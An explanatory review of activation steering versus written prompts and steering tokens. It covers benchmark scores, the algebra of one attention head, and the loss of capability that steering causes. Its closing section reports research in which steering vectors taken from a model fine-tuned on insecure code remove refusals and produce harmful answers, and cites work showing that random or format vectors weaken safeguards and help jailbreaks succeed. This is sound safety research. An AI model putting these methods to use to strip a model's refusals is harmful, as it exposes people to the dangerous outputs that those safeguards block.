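AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests steering on open-ended answers. In each task, the model has to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to a user's request. A judge model gives the answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it includes the concept, whether it does what the user asked, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them, such as a fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the request, gets 0 overall.

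| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.297 | 0.322 |

The vector's score is 43% of the prompt's on the smaller model and 30% on the larger one. Prompting scores much higher on the larger model, presumably because that model follows instructions better, while the vector's score barely improves. This result is much worse for vectors than the one on Llama 2, but Panickssery and colleagues' comparison with system prompts measured only how far the model favoured one answer letter over another. To score well on AxBench, a vector must also leave the model able to write a good answer.

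Bao and colleagues describe trained vectors as more effective than those computed by subtraction. Wu judged in *On representation steering* (July 2025) that newer methods, including trained vectors, had narrowed the gap with prompting on AxBench but not closed it. Bao and colleagues have since improved on full-sequence steering by training vectors that are added only to the prompt.

Developers can add trained and untrained vectors at exactly the same positions, so at least part of the deficit on AxBench comes from how they make the vectors rather than where they add them. These scores compare vectors only with written prompts, so they don't show how vectors compare with trained steering tokens. Training also gives up the advantage that supporters of vectors started with, which is that vectors take few resources to make.

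Saving context doesn't make up for a lower score. Wu estimates that a 100-token steering prompt adds about 2.5% to the key-value cache's memory use when the context is 4,096 tokens long, and the share falls as the context grows. A steering vector adds about 0.02%. Turner and colleagues also now call the saved context a small benefit. A vector saves even less compared with a steering token, which occupies only one position.

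Wu thinks the case for vectors is stronger for suppression, where the developer wants to keep a concept out of the answer. A user can write a prompt that overrides or dilutes an instruction to avoid a topic. Wu reports that vectors trained with Reference-free Preference Steering resisted such attacks where prompting failed. This would matter to a developer who doesn't trust the user, even if the vector were less effective in ordinary use.

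### Tuning and reliability

A continuous strength is useful only if the developer can find the right setting, and too high a setting ruins the output. Bao and colleagues point out that the best strength differs between vectors, and that finding it can mean sampling hundreds of steered answers for each vector. *Knowledge Packs* found that the best strength for its value edits also differed between models, as did the strength at which text became incoherent.

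Turner and colleagues reply that settings carry over reasonably well within one model, at least between similarly abstract vectors. Their love vector worked best at layer 6 and their conspiracy vector at layer 23. Panickssery and colleagues rescale the vectors for different behaviours to a common length before applying a strength. Belitsky and colleagues report that good strengths for cache steering fall within consistent ranges across tasks, though they still run a small search for each model and dataset pair.

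Bao and colleagues train the strength α as well as the direction v. The model receives only their product, αv, so training can make one factor grow too fast or change only one of them. They analyse what happens as the model's width n, the number of entries in each activation, increases. They start the entries of v at a size proportional to 1/√n and α at a size proportional to √n, which keeps the entries of the product at a stable size. The two learning rates follow the same pattern, so if one factor learns faster, the other learns proportionally more slowly. The developer still has to search for good starting sizes and learning rates, but only once for a given layer of a given model. Training then sets the strength of each later vector, which answers the objection for trained vectors but not for vectors computed by subtraction.

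Even at a well-chosen strength, the same vector can act differently on different inputs. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 13B Chat, the vector for accepting correction raised the matching answer's probability by 0.26 without a system prompt, but by only 0.06 after a system prompt asking for the opposite. The refusal vector raised the probability of the matching answer from 0.78 to 0.86 without a system prompt, but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.92 after a prompt that already asked for refusal. Adding the sycophancy vector and subtracting it both slightly reduced sycophancy. With 50 questions, some of these differences are small enough to be noise, and averages can hide individual questions on which a vector backfires.

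Panickssery and colleagues replaced single pairs with large datasets of pairs because this makes a vector less dependent on the quirks of any one prompt. But more pairs can't make one fixed vector suit every context, because the vector stays the same whatever the user asks, and only the model's response to it can adapt.

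## Whether the two routes can do the same thing

Some researchers see prompting and activation steering as two ways of doing the same thing. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes two arguments for this view. Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that a prompt and a constant steering vector both raise or lower the model's implicit confidence that a concept, such as flattery, applies to the text. Dherin and colleagues (2025) argue that prompts, steering vectors and light forms of fine-tuning all have the effect of a small change to the model's weights along only a few directions.

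If a token and a vector can do the same thing, the choice between them is mostly one of convenience. But they can push a model towards the same behaviour and still act differently at particular positions. The algebra of a single attention head shows where their effects match and differ.

### The algebra of one head

Let aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) be the raw weight that a query q gives to position j, before the head scales the weights to sum to one, and let A be the sum of these raw weights. An appended steering token with raw weight aₛ and value uₛ changes the head's output from o to the mixture

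o′ = (1 − λ)·o + λ·uₛ, where λ = aₛ / (A + aₛ).

Here λ is the steering token's share of attention. Every other token loses the same fraction of its share, so the ratio between any two of them stays at

aᵢ / aⱼ = exp(q·(kᵢ − kⱼ)/√d).

This ratio doesn't depend on the steering token, so within that layer the token can't make the head attend more to "penguins" relative to "fly", however much attention it receives. Adding a vector r to the activation at position i can change the ratio, because it changes that token's key by W_K r, which multiplies aᵢ by exp(q·W_K r/√d) and leaves aⱼ unchanged. Petrov, Torr and Bibi identified this limit on prefixes in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023). A prefix can bias an attention layer's output, but it can't change the relative attention between the content tokens.

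The formula for o′ also explains why the two routes look so alike. It can be rewritten as

o′ = o + λ(uₛ − o),

so an appended token has the same effect on the head as adding a vector to its output at each later position, with a size that depends on the query. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, placed several methods of light training in one framework. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) credits them with the insight that prefix-tuning is a kind of adapter, which is a small trained module inside a model's layers.

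### A worked example

Suppose a question has two tokens, A with value 2 and B with value −2. Real values are vectors, but single numbers are enough here. The query at one later position gives A a raw weight of 3 and B a raw weight of 1. The attention head's output there is (3×2 − 1×2)/4 = 1.

Adding a steering token with weight 1 and value 6 raises the output from 1 to (6 − 2 + 6)/5 = 2. Adding 4/3 to A's value instead gives the same output at this position, because A has three quarters of the attention, so the output rises by ¾ × 4/3 = 1.

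At another position, the query gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 3, while the steering token still gets 1. The table compares the outputs. Its last row shows an edit to A's key that triples A's weight without changing A's value.

| Intervention | Query favouring A | Query favouring B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 |
| Added token | 2 | 0.4 |
| A's value raised by 4/3 | 2 | −0.67 |
| A's weight tripled | 1.6 | 0 |

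The steering token raises the output by 1.4 at the query favouring B, while the edit to A's value raises it by only 0.33. The edit's effect depends on how much attention A receives, so it shrinks when the head attends to B. The steering token has its own weight and keeps its 20% share at both queries. Tripling A's weight can't raise the output to 2 at either query, because the result is still an average of 2 and −2.

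A developer who wants the same steering effect everywhere might therefore prefer a dedicated token, while one who wants the effect only when the model attends to a particular word might prefer to add a vector to that word's token. This is only a tendency, because in a real model the steering token's attention weight also depends on the query.

### What later layers can change

The ratio is fixed only within one layer. In the next layer, the steering token changes a later position's query, and the new query can favour B over A even though their keys are unchanged. An appended steering token can therefore redirect attention within the question, but only indirectly and from the next layer upwards. A token placed before the question can also change the keys of the question's tokens in higher layers.

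How much a deep model can do with this freedom is partly an open question. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that prompt tuning can't make a one-layer transformer with fixed weights memorise some datasets. The proof uses two examples that share a token but require different outputs at that token. Adding more trainable prompt vectors doesn't remove this limitation.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives an example of a limit in trained networks. The experimenters pretrained a predictor on flips of coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1, then tried to adapt it to a mixture of two coins. The new task requires an estimate of the bias with two peaks, but more flips can only give such a predictor an estimate with one. Soft prefixes consistently improved its predictions, partly because they aren't restricted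 to inputs that real flips could produce, but they couldn't make it optimal. Fine-tuning has more freedom because it can change how the network updates its internal state.

The effect of trained vectors also depends on their layer and position. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang trained vectors for every layer and found that training only the input embeddings gave significantly worse results. They ranked full prefix-tuning as the most expressive method, followed by trained embeddings and then ordinary prompts. Placing the trained activations between the input and the output, where an appended steering token would go, also did worse than a prefix, probably because activations placed after the input can't change how the model represents it.

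None of these experiments compares a token with a steering vector. They show that trained prompts cannot do some tasks, but a fixed vector added to an existing token might fail on the same tasks.

### Matching an added token with one edit

Zhu and Zhu prove that, for one attention head at one fixed query, editing an existing token can reproduce the effect of adding one. The new weight must equal the combined weight of the original and added tokens, and the new value must equal the weighted average of their values. The edited token then contributes exactly what the pair would have, and the rest of the head's calculation is unchanged.

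In the example above, token A has weight 3 and value 2, and the steering token has weight 1 and value 6. The edited A therefore needs a weight of 4 and a value of (3×2 + 1×6)/4 = 3. With B unchanged, the output is (4×3 − 1×2)/5 = 2, the same as with the steering token.

Finding one vector that produces both changes takes two steps. Let hₙ be the activation to edit, with raw weight aₙ, and let hₚ be the activation of the added token, with raw weight aₚ. The edit is

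r = [aₚ/(aₙ + aₚ)]·(hₚ − hₙ) + c·z.

The first term moves the value to the weighted average. The vector z lies in a direction that W_V maps to zero, so adding it leaves the value alone. The number c then sets the weight, by making

q·W_K r/√d = log((aₙ + aₚ)/aₙ).

This works only if some z changes the attention score (q·W_K z ≠ 0) without changing the value, which is the theorem's condition. The condition is probably easy to meet for a single head, because a head's values usually have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so many directions leave them unchanged.

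However, the edit depends on the query, and a model forms a new query at every position. Zhu and Zhu show that the match still holds at another query if the ratio aₚ/aₙ and the factor by which the edit multiplies the token's weight both stay the same. They do when the change in the query is perpendicular to W_K(hₚ − hₙ) and to W_K r. If queries have d dimensions, this leaves d − 1 or d − 2 dimensions in which the query can change freely.

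In the example, both methods still give the same output, 0.5, if a query raises B's weight from 1 to 4 and leaves the weights of A and the steering token at 3 and 1. Their outputs differ for the query that favours B, where A and the steering token have equal weights. The steering token then gives 0.4, while the edited A gives about −0.46, assuming the edit still multiplies A's weight by 4/3.

A query that changes in an arbitrary direction will almost always leave the matching set, even though the set has d − 2 free dimensions. The practical effect depends on how quickly the error grows with distance from the set. Zhu and Zhu prove that the error is at most a constant times that distance. The constant is larger when the original values are far apart or when the relevant keys differ a lot.

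A longer prompt is harder to match. One edit can still replace several prompt tokens at a single query, but each extra token can add another direction in which the query must not move for the match to hold. Adding the same vector to more positions can also add such directions, so steering the full sequence doesn't necessarily imitate a prompt more closely than editing one token.

### Trading positions for strength

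Zhu and Zhu also work out when a strong edit at one position can replace weaker edits at many. Suppose a developer adds a vector with strength α at a set of positions S. To get roughly the same effect from position j alone, the strength should be

β = α × (total attention on S) / (attention on j).

If the positions receive equal attention, replacing 128 edits of strength 0.1 with a single edit requires a strength of 12.8. If there are two positions, one with a quarter of the attention and the other with three quarters, a single edit that replaces equal edits at both must be 4 times as strong as each of them if it is made at the first position, or 4/3 times as strong if it is made at the second.

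The replacement is exact when the vector changes values without changing attention scores. Otherwise, the bound on the error grows with the score change. Zhu and Zhu tested the formula on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, by comparing one edit with 128 edits of strength 0.1 on 100 prompts. Of the strengths they tried, the one the formula predicted gave the lowest average difference in attention output.

A developer can't use this formula to choose the best strength, because it relies on the attention weights at one query, and these change as the model writes. Matching full-sequence steering may also reproduce its side effects. For their behavioural tests, Zhu and Zhu instead chose strengths by measured performance, and found that brief steering often kept much of the control of full-sequence steering.

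### How far the match holds in a real model

The proofs leave out two features of real attention, the rescaling of activations and the encoding of each token's position. Zhu and Zhu therefore ran further tests on OLMo 3 7B with both features present, again using 100 examples.

In one test, they fitted a vector so that editing one prompt token and three generated tokens would approximate the effect of adding four prompt tokens. They then moved the query away from the point where they had fitted the vector. The error was very small while the query stayed in the predicted matching set and grew as it moved further away. In another test, errors tended to grow when they added more prompt tokens or edited more positions.

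These results suggest that the geometry still holds when the features left out of the proofs are included. They don't show that one edit reproduces a prompt's effect across a whole answer, because Zhu and Zhu fitted the vector to a particular context and moved the query artificially. In ordinary use, the model's own computation determines how far the query moves.

The theorem doesn't show that the two routes are fully equivalent. It holds the query and the surrounding activations fixed, but an edit in one layer changes the activations that reach the next. In principle, a developer could seek a different edit for every layer, but Zhu and Zhu don't prove that this would work.

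The other obstacle is that a layer has many heads, which all take the same edited activation as input. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which an edit exists for each head separately but no single edit works for both. Each head must output about −0.42, but the equations require two coordinates of the edited activation to be equal, and the output then always stays above −0.37. They also give an opposite case, in which the errors in two heads cancel when the layer combines their outputs. Whether an exact match exists in a real layer therefore depends on that layer's weights.

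Zhu and Zhu solved for the best edit across all heads at once, using a safety instruction as the prompt. The edit pointed partly in the same direction as an ordinary difference-of-means vector, which makes it plausible that common steering vectors act somewhat like prompts. But Zhu and Zhu used difference-of-means vectors in their behavioural experiments, which therefore don't test the constructed edits.

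### Prompting as steering with a varying strength

Heyman and Vandeputte measure how a steering prompt changes later activations. They have a model answer with the prompt, then run the same answer through the model without it. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives the vector that the prompt effectively added at each token of the answer.

A prompt would be equivalent to ordinary constant steering if these vectors all had the same direction and length, but their lengths varied a great deal. In Llama-3.2-3B answers steered towards sycophancy, the prompt had its strongest effects at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery, and it barely changed some other tokens. Such variation is to be expected from the algebra of one attention head, because the size of an added token's effect depends on the query.

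Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

h ← h + α·s(h)·v, where s(h) = max(0, h·w + b).

They train v, w and b so that the steered activations match the prompted ones, or so that the model gives a high probability to the prompted answer. The edit can apply at one layer or every layer.

One set of experiments steered models towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. The table gives the average trait score, with each vector's strength set so that the steered model's answers were as coherent as the prompted model's. The trained vectors in the table were optimised to match the prompted model's activations.

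| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| One layer, difference of means, constant strength | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, trained, constant strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, trained, varying strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Every layer, trained, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Every layer, trained, varying strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

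Varying the strength of the edit from token to token helps a good deal when only one layer is edited. It makes little difference when every layer is edited, perhaps because later layers can redistribute a constant signal to the tokens that a prompt would have affected.

The activations also matched closely. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the method that edits every layer with varying strength produced activations closer to those from the original prompt than a paraphrase of that prompt did, from layer 10 upwards. This is strong evidence that vectors can reproduce what some prompts do, though this required trained edits throughout the network and at every token of the answer.

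Format instructions were harder. When a vector was added at one layer and trained on the prompted answers, letting its strength vary raised the share of instructions that Gemma-2-9B followed from 13.4% to 66.1%, compared with 85.7% for a written prompt. The prompt also did better than any vector on Phi-3-mini, but the best vectors beat it on Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. For several kinds of instruction, training barely moved the activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that no single direction could represent the prompt's effect.

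Part of the shortfall comes from instructions with a number in them. A single vector for "include several sections" can't specify whether there should be two sections or three. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out such instructions, the version that edits every layer beat prompting on three of the four models.

Untrained vectors had scored far below prompts on AxBench. The method that edits every layer scored above them, with 0.871 against 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 against 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B. It scored higher because its answers included the requested concept more reliably, but on the smaller model they became noticeably less relevant to the user's request.

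### Turning vectors into tokens and back

Akar tested the opposite conversion, from a steering vector to input tokens. The vector came from the difference between German and English text. Akar added it at four layers to the template tokens between the user's question and the answer, recorded the resulting activations, and searched for a 20-token suffix that would produce the same activations without any edit. If a(s) stands for the activations with suffix s, and t for the target activations, the search minimised

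Σ ‖a(s) − t‖²

over the four layers and all the template tokens. At each step, the search used gradients to shortlist replacements for the suffix's tokens, tested 512 candidates that each changed one token, and kept the best.

Adding the vector itself to the template tokens made Gemma-2-2B answer 90% of 30 questions in German. Suffixes optimised separately for each question achieved 86.7% on that model, 96.7% on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and 100% on Llama-3.2-3B. Suffixes optimised to make the model begin with a fixed German sentence did worse, at 36.7% on Gemma-2-2B and 83.3% on Qwen3-1.7B, so the activations were evidently a better optimisation target than that sentence.

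A single suffix trained on 20 questions also worked on 30 new ones, producing German 73.3% of the time on Gemma-2-2B, 80% on Qwen3-1.7B and 96.7% on Llama-3.2-3B.

Restricting the suffix to real vocabulary tokens made matching harder. At a steering strength of 1, suffixes of real tokens succeeded on 53.3% of questions with Gemma-2-2B, while suffixes of 20 soft tokens succeeded on 96.7%. Replacing each soft token with its nearest vocabulary token produced no German answers, so the optimised vectors weren't just close approximations of useful words.

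Akar then converted each question's suffix back into a steering vector by subtracting the template tokens' activations without the suffix from their activations with it. Adding twice the average of these vectors to the original prompts made Gemma-2-2B answer in German 80% of the time. Using each question's own vector was less effective, at 63.3%, perhaps because averaging removes quirks of individual suffixes.

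The round trip therefore preserved most, but not all, of the behaviour. Akar also tried placing the optimised tokens before the question. Although a prefix can change the question's own activations, the best one produced German only 66.7% of the time, and optimising it to match edits at the question's tokens as well usually made it worse. These results come from one optimisation method, so good prefixes may simply have been harder to find.

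Answering in German is an easy test, because a user can already ask for it in a short written instruction. The match was weaker for refusal, the only other behaviour Akar studied. Some suffixes came close to the target activations without producing the intended behaviour. Akar's suffixes also used 20 positions, so their success doesn't show that one steering token could reproduce the same vector.

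## Interference with the model's ordinary computation

A token and a vector can both make a model answer in Spanish but differ in what else they disturb. For example, the steered model may now get an arithmetic question wrong. Researchers measure this loss of capability by steering a model towards some behaviour and testing it on an unrelated task.

Full-sequence steering often substantially reduces a model's capabilities. Supporters of dedicated tokens can argue that this happens because the vector corrupts tokens that already carry information. The cause could instead be the number of edits, since full-sequence steering can edit hundreds of positions while a steering token occupies one. An experimenter can partly separate these explanations by adding vectors only to existing tokens and varying how many receive one.

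### Steering four prompt tokens

Bao and colleagues trained vectors for only the first two and last two tokens of a prompt, and compared them with vectors trained for every prompt token and every generated token. In both cases, they trained each vector's strength together with its direction. This requires extra tuning at the start, which they estimate is offset by later savings after about 55 vectors.

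Each vector was trained on 72 example answers that brought in one concept, such as biochemical compounds. The language-modelling objective raises the probability of those answers. SimPO, a preference objective, also makes the model favour them over answers without the concept. The table gives overall AxBench scores, out of 2, for the language-modelling objective.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
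|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Full-sequence vector, strength chosen after training | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Full-sequence vector, strength trained | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Prompt-only vector, strength trained | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |

Prompt-only steering scored higher than full-sequence steering on every model. On Gemma-2-2B the gain was 0.022, much smaller than the standard deviation across concepts of about 0.38. With SimPO, prompt-only vectors scored 0.803, 0.905 and 1.102, which was higher than the written prompt on the smallest and largest models.

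In a smaller experiment, Bao and colleagues varied which tokens they edited. On Qwen2.5-32B, editing every prompt token and no generated tokens gave the highest score for using the concept, 1.58, but an overall score of 0.88. Editing four tokens gave 1.33 for the concept and 1.16 overall. Extending the edits from the last two tokens to the last eight lowered the overall score from 1.11 to 0.92 on Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.68 to 0.61 on Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised the overall score slightly.

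These comparisons change the kind of token edited as well as the number. In Gemma's chat format, the first two tokens mark the start of the text and the start of the user's turn, and Bao and colleagues note that such tokens carry only formatting information. The last two normally belong to the template that opens the model's turn. Editing the whole prompt also adds the vector to the user's own words, which might do harm even if there were few of them. The four-token method therefore resembles steering with placeholders that the chat template already supplies, although the last template tokens also help the model begin its answer.

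### The cost in accuracy

To measure how much steering reduced the models' capabilities, Bao and colleagues tested steered models on tinyGSM8K and tinyMMLU, short versions of a school maths test and a general-knowledge test. The vectors still steered the models towards concepts unrelated to the questions, so a model might bring up programming constructs when answering a question about the price of sandwiches.

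The table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B with the language-modelling objective, averaged over 50 concepts. The concept score, from 0 to 2, measures how well the maths answers incorporated the concept. The last column gives the overall AxBench score when the user told the model to avoid the concept.

| Method | tinyGSM8K accuracy (%) | tinyMMLU accuracy (%) | Concept score in maths answers | Score when told to avoid the concept |
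|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 97.0 | 74.0 | – | – |
| Written prompt | 93.4 | 63.8 | 1.55 | 0.125 |
| Prompt-only vector | 78.2 | 58.4 | 1.02 | 0.707 |
| Full-sequence vector | 6.6 | 41.1 | 1.02 | 0.914 |
| Full-sequence vector at 80% strength | 32.7 | 51.5 | – | 0.665 |
| Full-sequence vector at 50% strength | 82.0 | 62.7 | – | 0.149 |

On one model, full-sequence steering removed nearly all of the maths ability, while prompt-only steering preserved most of it. The two vectors brought the concept into the maths answers equally well, so weaker steering can't explain the difference on that model. Across all three models and both objectives, full-sequence steering lowered tinyGSM8K scores by 68 to 90 percentage points, and prompt-only steering lowered them by 18 to 29.

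Some of this drop in accuracy comes from asking the model to bring in an irrelevant concept, which interferes with answering. Even the written prompt reduced accuracy, by 3.6 points on maths and 10.2 on general knowledge. The scoring accounts for a little more of the drop, because Bao and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the number itself didn't appear, even when a model steered towards programming wrote code that would have computed it correctly.

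Strength matters as much as the number of positions. At half strength, the full-sequence vector did better than the prompt-only vector on both tests, so editing every token doesn't always ruin a model's reasoning. But at that strength it had little effect when the user asked the model to avoid the concept. At 80% strength, it was slightly less robust to such requests than the prompt-only vector, and the model answered less than half as many maths problems correctly as it did with the prompt-only vector. The robustness scores come only from hostile requests, so they don't show how well a half-strength vector steers on ordinary ones.

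GPT-4o-mini created these requests by rewriting ordinary ones to forbid the concept. For instance, a request for places to visit in November became one that ruled out any reference to night-time. Across the three models, written steering prompts scored between 0.080 and 0.125, prompt-only vectors between 0.427 and 0.707, and full-sequence vectors between 0.590 and 0.914. A developer who distrusts users may want this robustness, but it is another form of interference when a user has a good reason to avoid the topic, because the model fails to follow the user's instruction.

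### Long prompts and smaller models

Part of the accuracy that prompt-only steering preserved on the smaller models is due to its weaker effect. On Gemma-2-2B, tinyGSM8K accuracy fell from 79.0% to 50.5% with the prompt-only vector and to 10.7% with the full-sequence vector, but the concept scores in those answers were 0.33 and 1.18 respectively. On Gemma-2-9B, the concept scores were 0.51 with the prompt-only vector and 0.96 with the full-sequence vector.

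The length of the maths prompts probably explains this weakness. Each prompt included five worked examples and was about 1,000 tokens long, while the prompts in the AxBench tests averaged 13 to 21 tokens. The model's attention is therefore spread over far more text besides the four edited positions, and the same would be true with a single steering token. Bao and colleagues attribute the better result on Qwen2.5-32B to its size and ability, but they tested only one large model, from a different family, so size may not be the reason.

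Attention was also measured directly in a single case, in which Gemma-2-2B was asked how to make a cake while being steered towards dates and publication details. With the prompt-only vector, attention in the layer after the edit looked much as it did without steering. With the full-sequence vector, tokens attended much less to themselves, and the words of the request attended less to one another. This is consistent with the idea that full-sequence steering disrupts how the model reads the question, but one prompt and one concept aren't enough to establish it.

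### Short spans with the same vector

Bao and colleagues' prompt-only and full-sequence vectors differ in direction and strength, as well as in which tokens they are added to. The cosine similarity between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.25. The comparison therefore shows which complete method works better, but not what would happen if a developer added the same vector to fewer tokens.

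Zhu and Zhu come closer to that test. They compute a difference-of-means vector and add it over one of three spans: the last prompt token alone, five positions starting there, or every position from there to the end of the answer. They keep the direction and layer fixed but choose the strength separately for each span. They repeat the experiment with COAST, which rotates an activation to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the activation's length.

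Their experiments cover two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and two OLMo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. Three of the five tasks involve safe replies to harmful requests, positive sentiment and politeness. For these, the measure of capability is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The other two involve whether the final answer to a maths problem appears in a typeset box or in plain text, and the measure of capability is accuracy on the maths problems.

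Steering only one or five positions often kept much of the control gained by steering the whole answer and lost less accuracy. Steering one position generally preserved more accuracy than steering five but gave weaker control. On OLMo 3 7B, steering longer spans added a little control but reduced accuracy by a growing amount. A stronger vector partly made up for a shorter span. When the whole answer was steered, a stronger vector made the model only slightly safer and much less accurate.

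Turner and colleagues found that edits at the last prompt token broke the model's syntax. Zhu and Zhu later found strengths at which such edits changed newer models' behaviour without serious damage, which suggests that editing an existing token is not enough on its own to cause such damage.

A single edit might work only by changing how an answer begins. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, a model steered at the last prompt token wrote "Sorry" and then kept refusing without further steering. This explanation fits the maths tasks less well, because steering short spans was still effective there even though the requested format appears on the last line, after the model has worked through the problem. The signal could have persisted in the cached activations of the steered tokens, or the early words could have shaped the later ones. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

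Written prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to put maths answers in boxes, which the plain-text instruction has to override. Short steering may therefore help when an instruction goes against what a model usually does, but it isn't a general replacement for prompts.

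The experiment's design leaves the size of the benefit somewhat uncertain. Added vectors could have a strength of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 times the average length of an activation, and steering the whole answer might work better at a value in between, such as 0.3. Zhu and Zhu also selected strengths that kept at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability on tuning examples, which removed the most damaging settings before the final comparison.

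On OLMo 3 7B, they also compared steering over short spans against vectors that weakened gradually over the answer and against two methods that adjust the strength at each token. Some of these alternatives gave more control, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy. Stopping the steering early was competitive with the more elaborate schedules, at least for answers of a few hundred words and for maths solutions.

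### Steering only when the input needs it

A developer who wants to prevent toxic language has no reason to steer an answer about tax. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, reduce interference by putting a gate on the vector. For an added vector, their rule is

h ← h + g(h)·αv, where g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

The gate g is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much an activation resembles those from toxic text. The token receives the vector multiplied by g, so if g is 0.02, it receives 2% of the vector. Heyman and Vandeputte also vary the vector's strength, but they trained their rule to imitate a prompt, whereas this gate detects content that needs correcting.

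Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train one classifier per layer on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They average the activations in each sentence for training, because nobody has labelled which words make a sentence toxic, but apply the classifier to single tokens. They compute the steering vector from the same toxic sentences and a separate set of 32 non-toxic ones.

They tested the gate on three models with several kinds of steering. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by no more than 5% and lowering accuracy on the full MMLU general-knowledge test by no more than 3%. On Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive activation addition lowered toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding the gate lowered it to 9.8%. MMLU accuracy was 74.2% without steering, 73.1% with the ungated vector and 73.0% with the gated one. The gate therefore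 made steering more effective with about the same loss of capability, and results on the two smaller models followed the same pattern.

An earlier method, CAST, either steers an input or does not. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered toxicity to 11.1% with no loss of MMLU accuracy, so a graded gate isn't always the better choice. On Gemma-2-2B, however, CAST lowered toxicity only from 18.5% to 14.1%, while the gated vector lowered it to 3.5%.

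Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues demonstrated the interference with a harmless topic, using a vector built to steer a model away from bananas and towards refusals. They gave the model the start of a story about an old man in a forest. The model abandoned the story and wrote about programming when the vector was ungated, but continued the story when the vector was gated, even at twice the strength.

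If the gate's classifier can't tell the two kinds of text apart, its estimates stay near 0.5 and every token receives about half the vector. A gate also helps little when the behaviour should apply to every answer. For example, a vector for answering in Spanish has to act on maths questions too, so the developer still has to limit the damage by reducing the vector's strength or adding it at fewer positions.

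### Harmful answers as a side effect

Accuracy tests can miss side effects on a model's safety. Betley and colleagues (2025) described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector could have the same effect.

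They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same coding requests and averaged the differences between the two models' activations. Finally, they added the resulting vectors to the original model at layers 22 to 25, at every prompt token and the first three generated tokens. As a control, they repeated the procedure with 6,000 examples of secure code.

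The table gives the percentage of answers that were both harmful and coherent on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The original model gave no such answers on either set.

| Training examples | Fine-tuned model, StrongREJECT | Fine-tuned model, HEx-PHI | Original model with vector, StrongREJECT | Original model with vector, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 19.8 | 28.7 | 23.3 | 35.3 |
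| Secure code | 9.9 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The vectors from insecure code made the model slightly more harmful than fine-tuning did. The vectors from secure code had no such effect, and nearly all the answers in that control were coherent, so broken text doesn't explain the lack of harmful answers. Adding such vectors therefore doesn't automatically remove a model's safeguards, and the effect depends on what the vectors encode.

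Cao and colleagues found the same increase in five other models. With the insecure-code vectors, the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT ranged from 11.2% for Gemma3-12B to 57.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also made Qwen3.5-27B more harmful. The exact rates are less certain than the direction of the effect, because Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 23.3% in the main experiment but 33.5% in a separate comparison of layers that used the same layers and strength.

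A developer needs to measure coherence as well as harm, because stronger steering can reduce harmful answers by making the model incoherent rather than safer. When Cao and colleagues steered layers 0 to 15, the share of coherent harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. At a strength of 5, the model's average coherence score had dropped from 94 out of 100 to 4, and only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

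It's debatable whether these experiments show emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the term covers more than compliance with harmful requests, since an emergently misaligned model may refuse them and still give disturbing answers to open-ended questions. Both of their tests use only harmful requests. The results clearly show a loss of refusal, but they show broader misalignment only if that loss counts as part of it.

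The vectors also came from a model trained on unsafe examples, which an ordinary developer wouldn't use. Two other results that Cao and colleagues cite are more worrying for everyday steering. Korznikov and colleagues (2025) found that even random vectors can weaken refusal. Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that vectors for harmless purposes, such as setting the output format, made attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeed more often.

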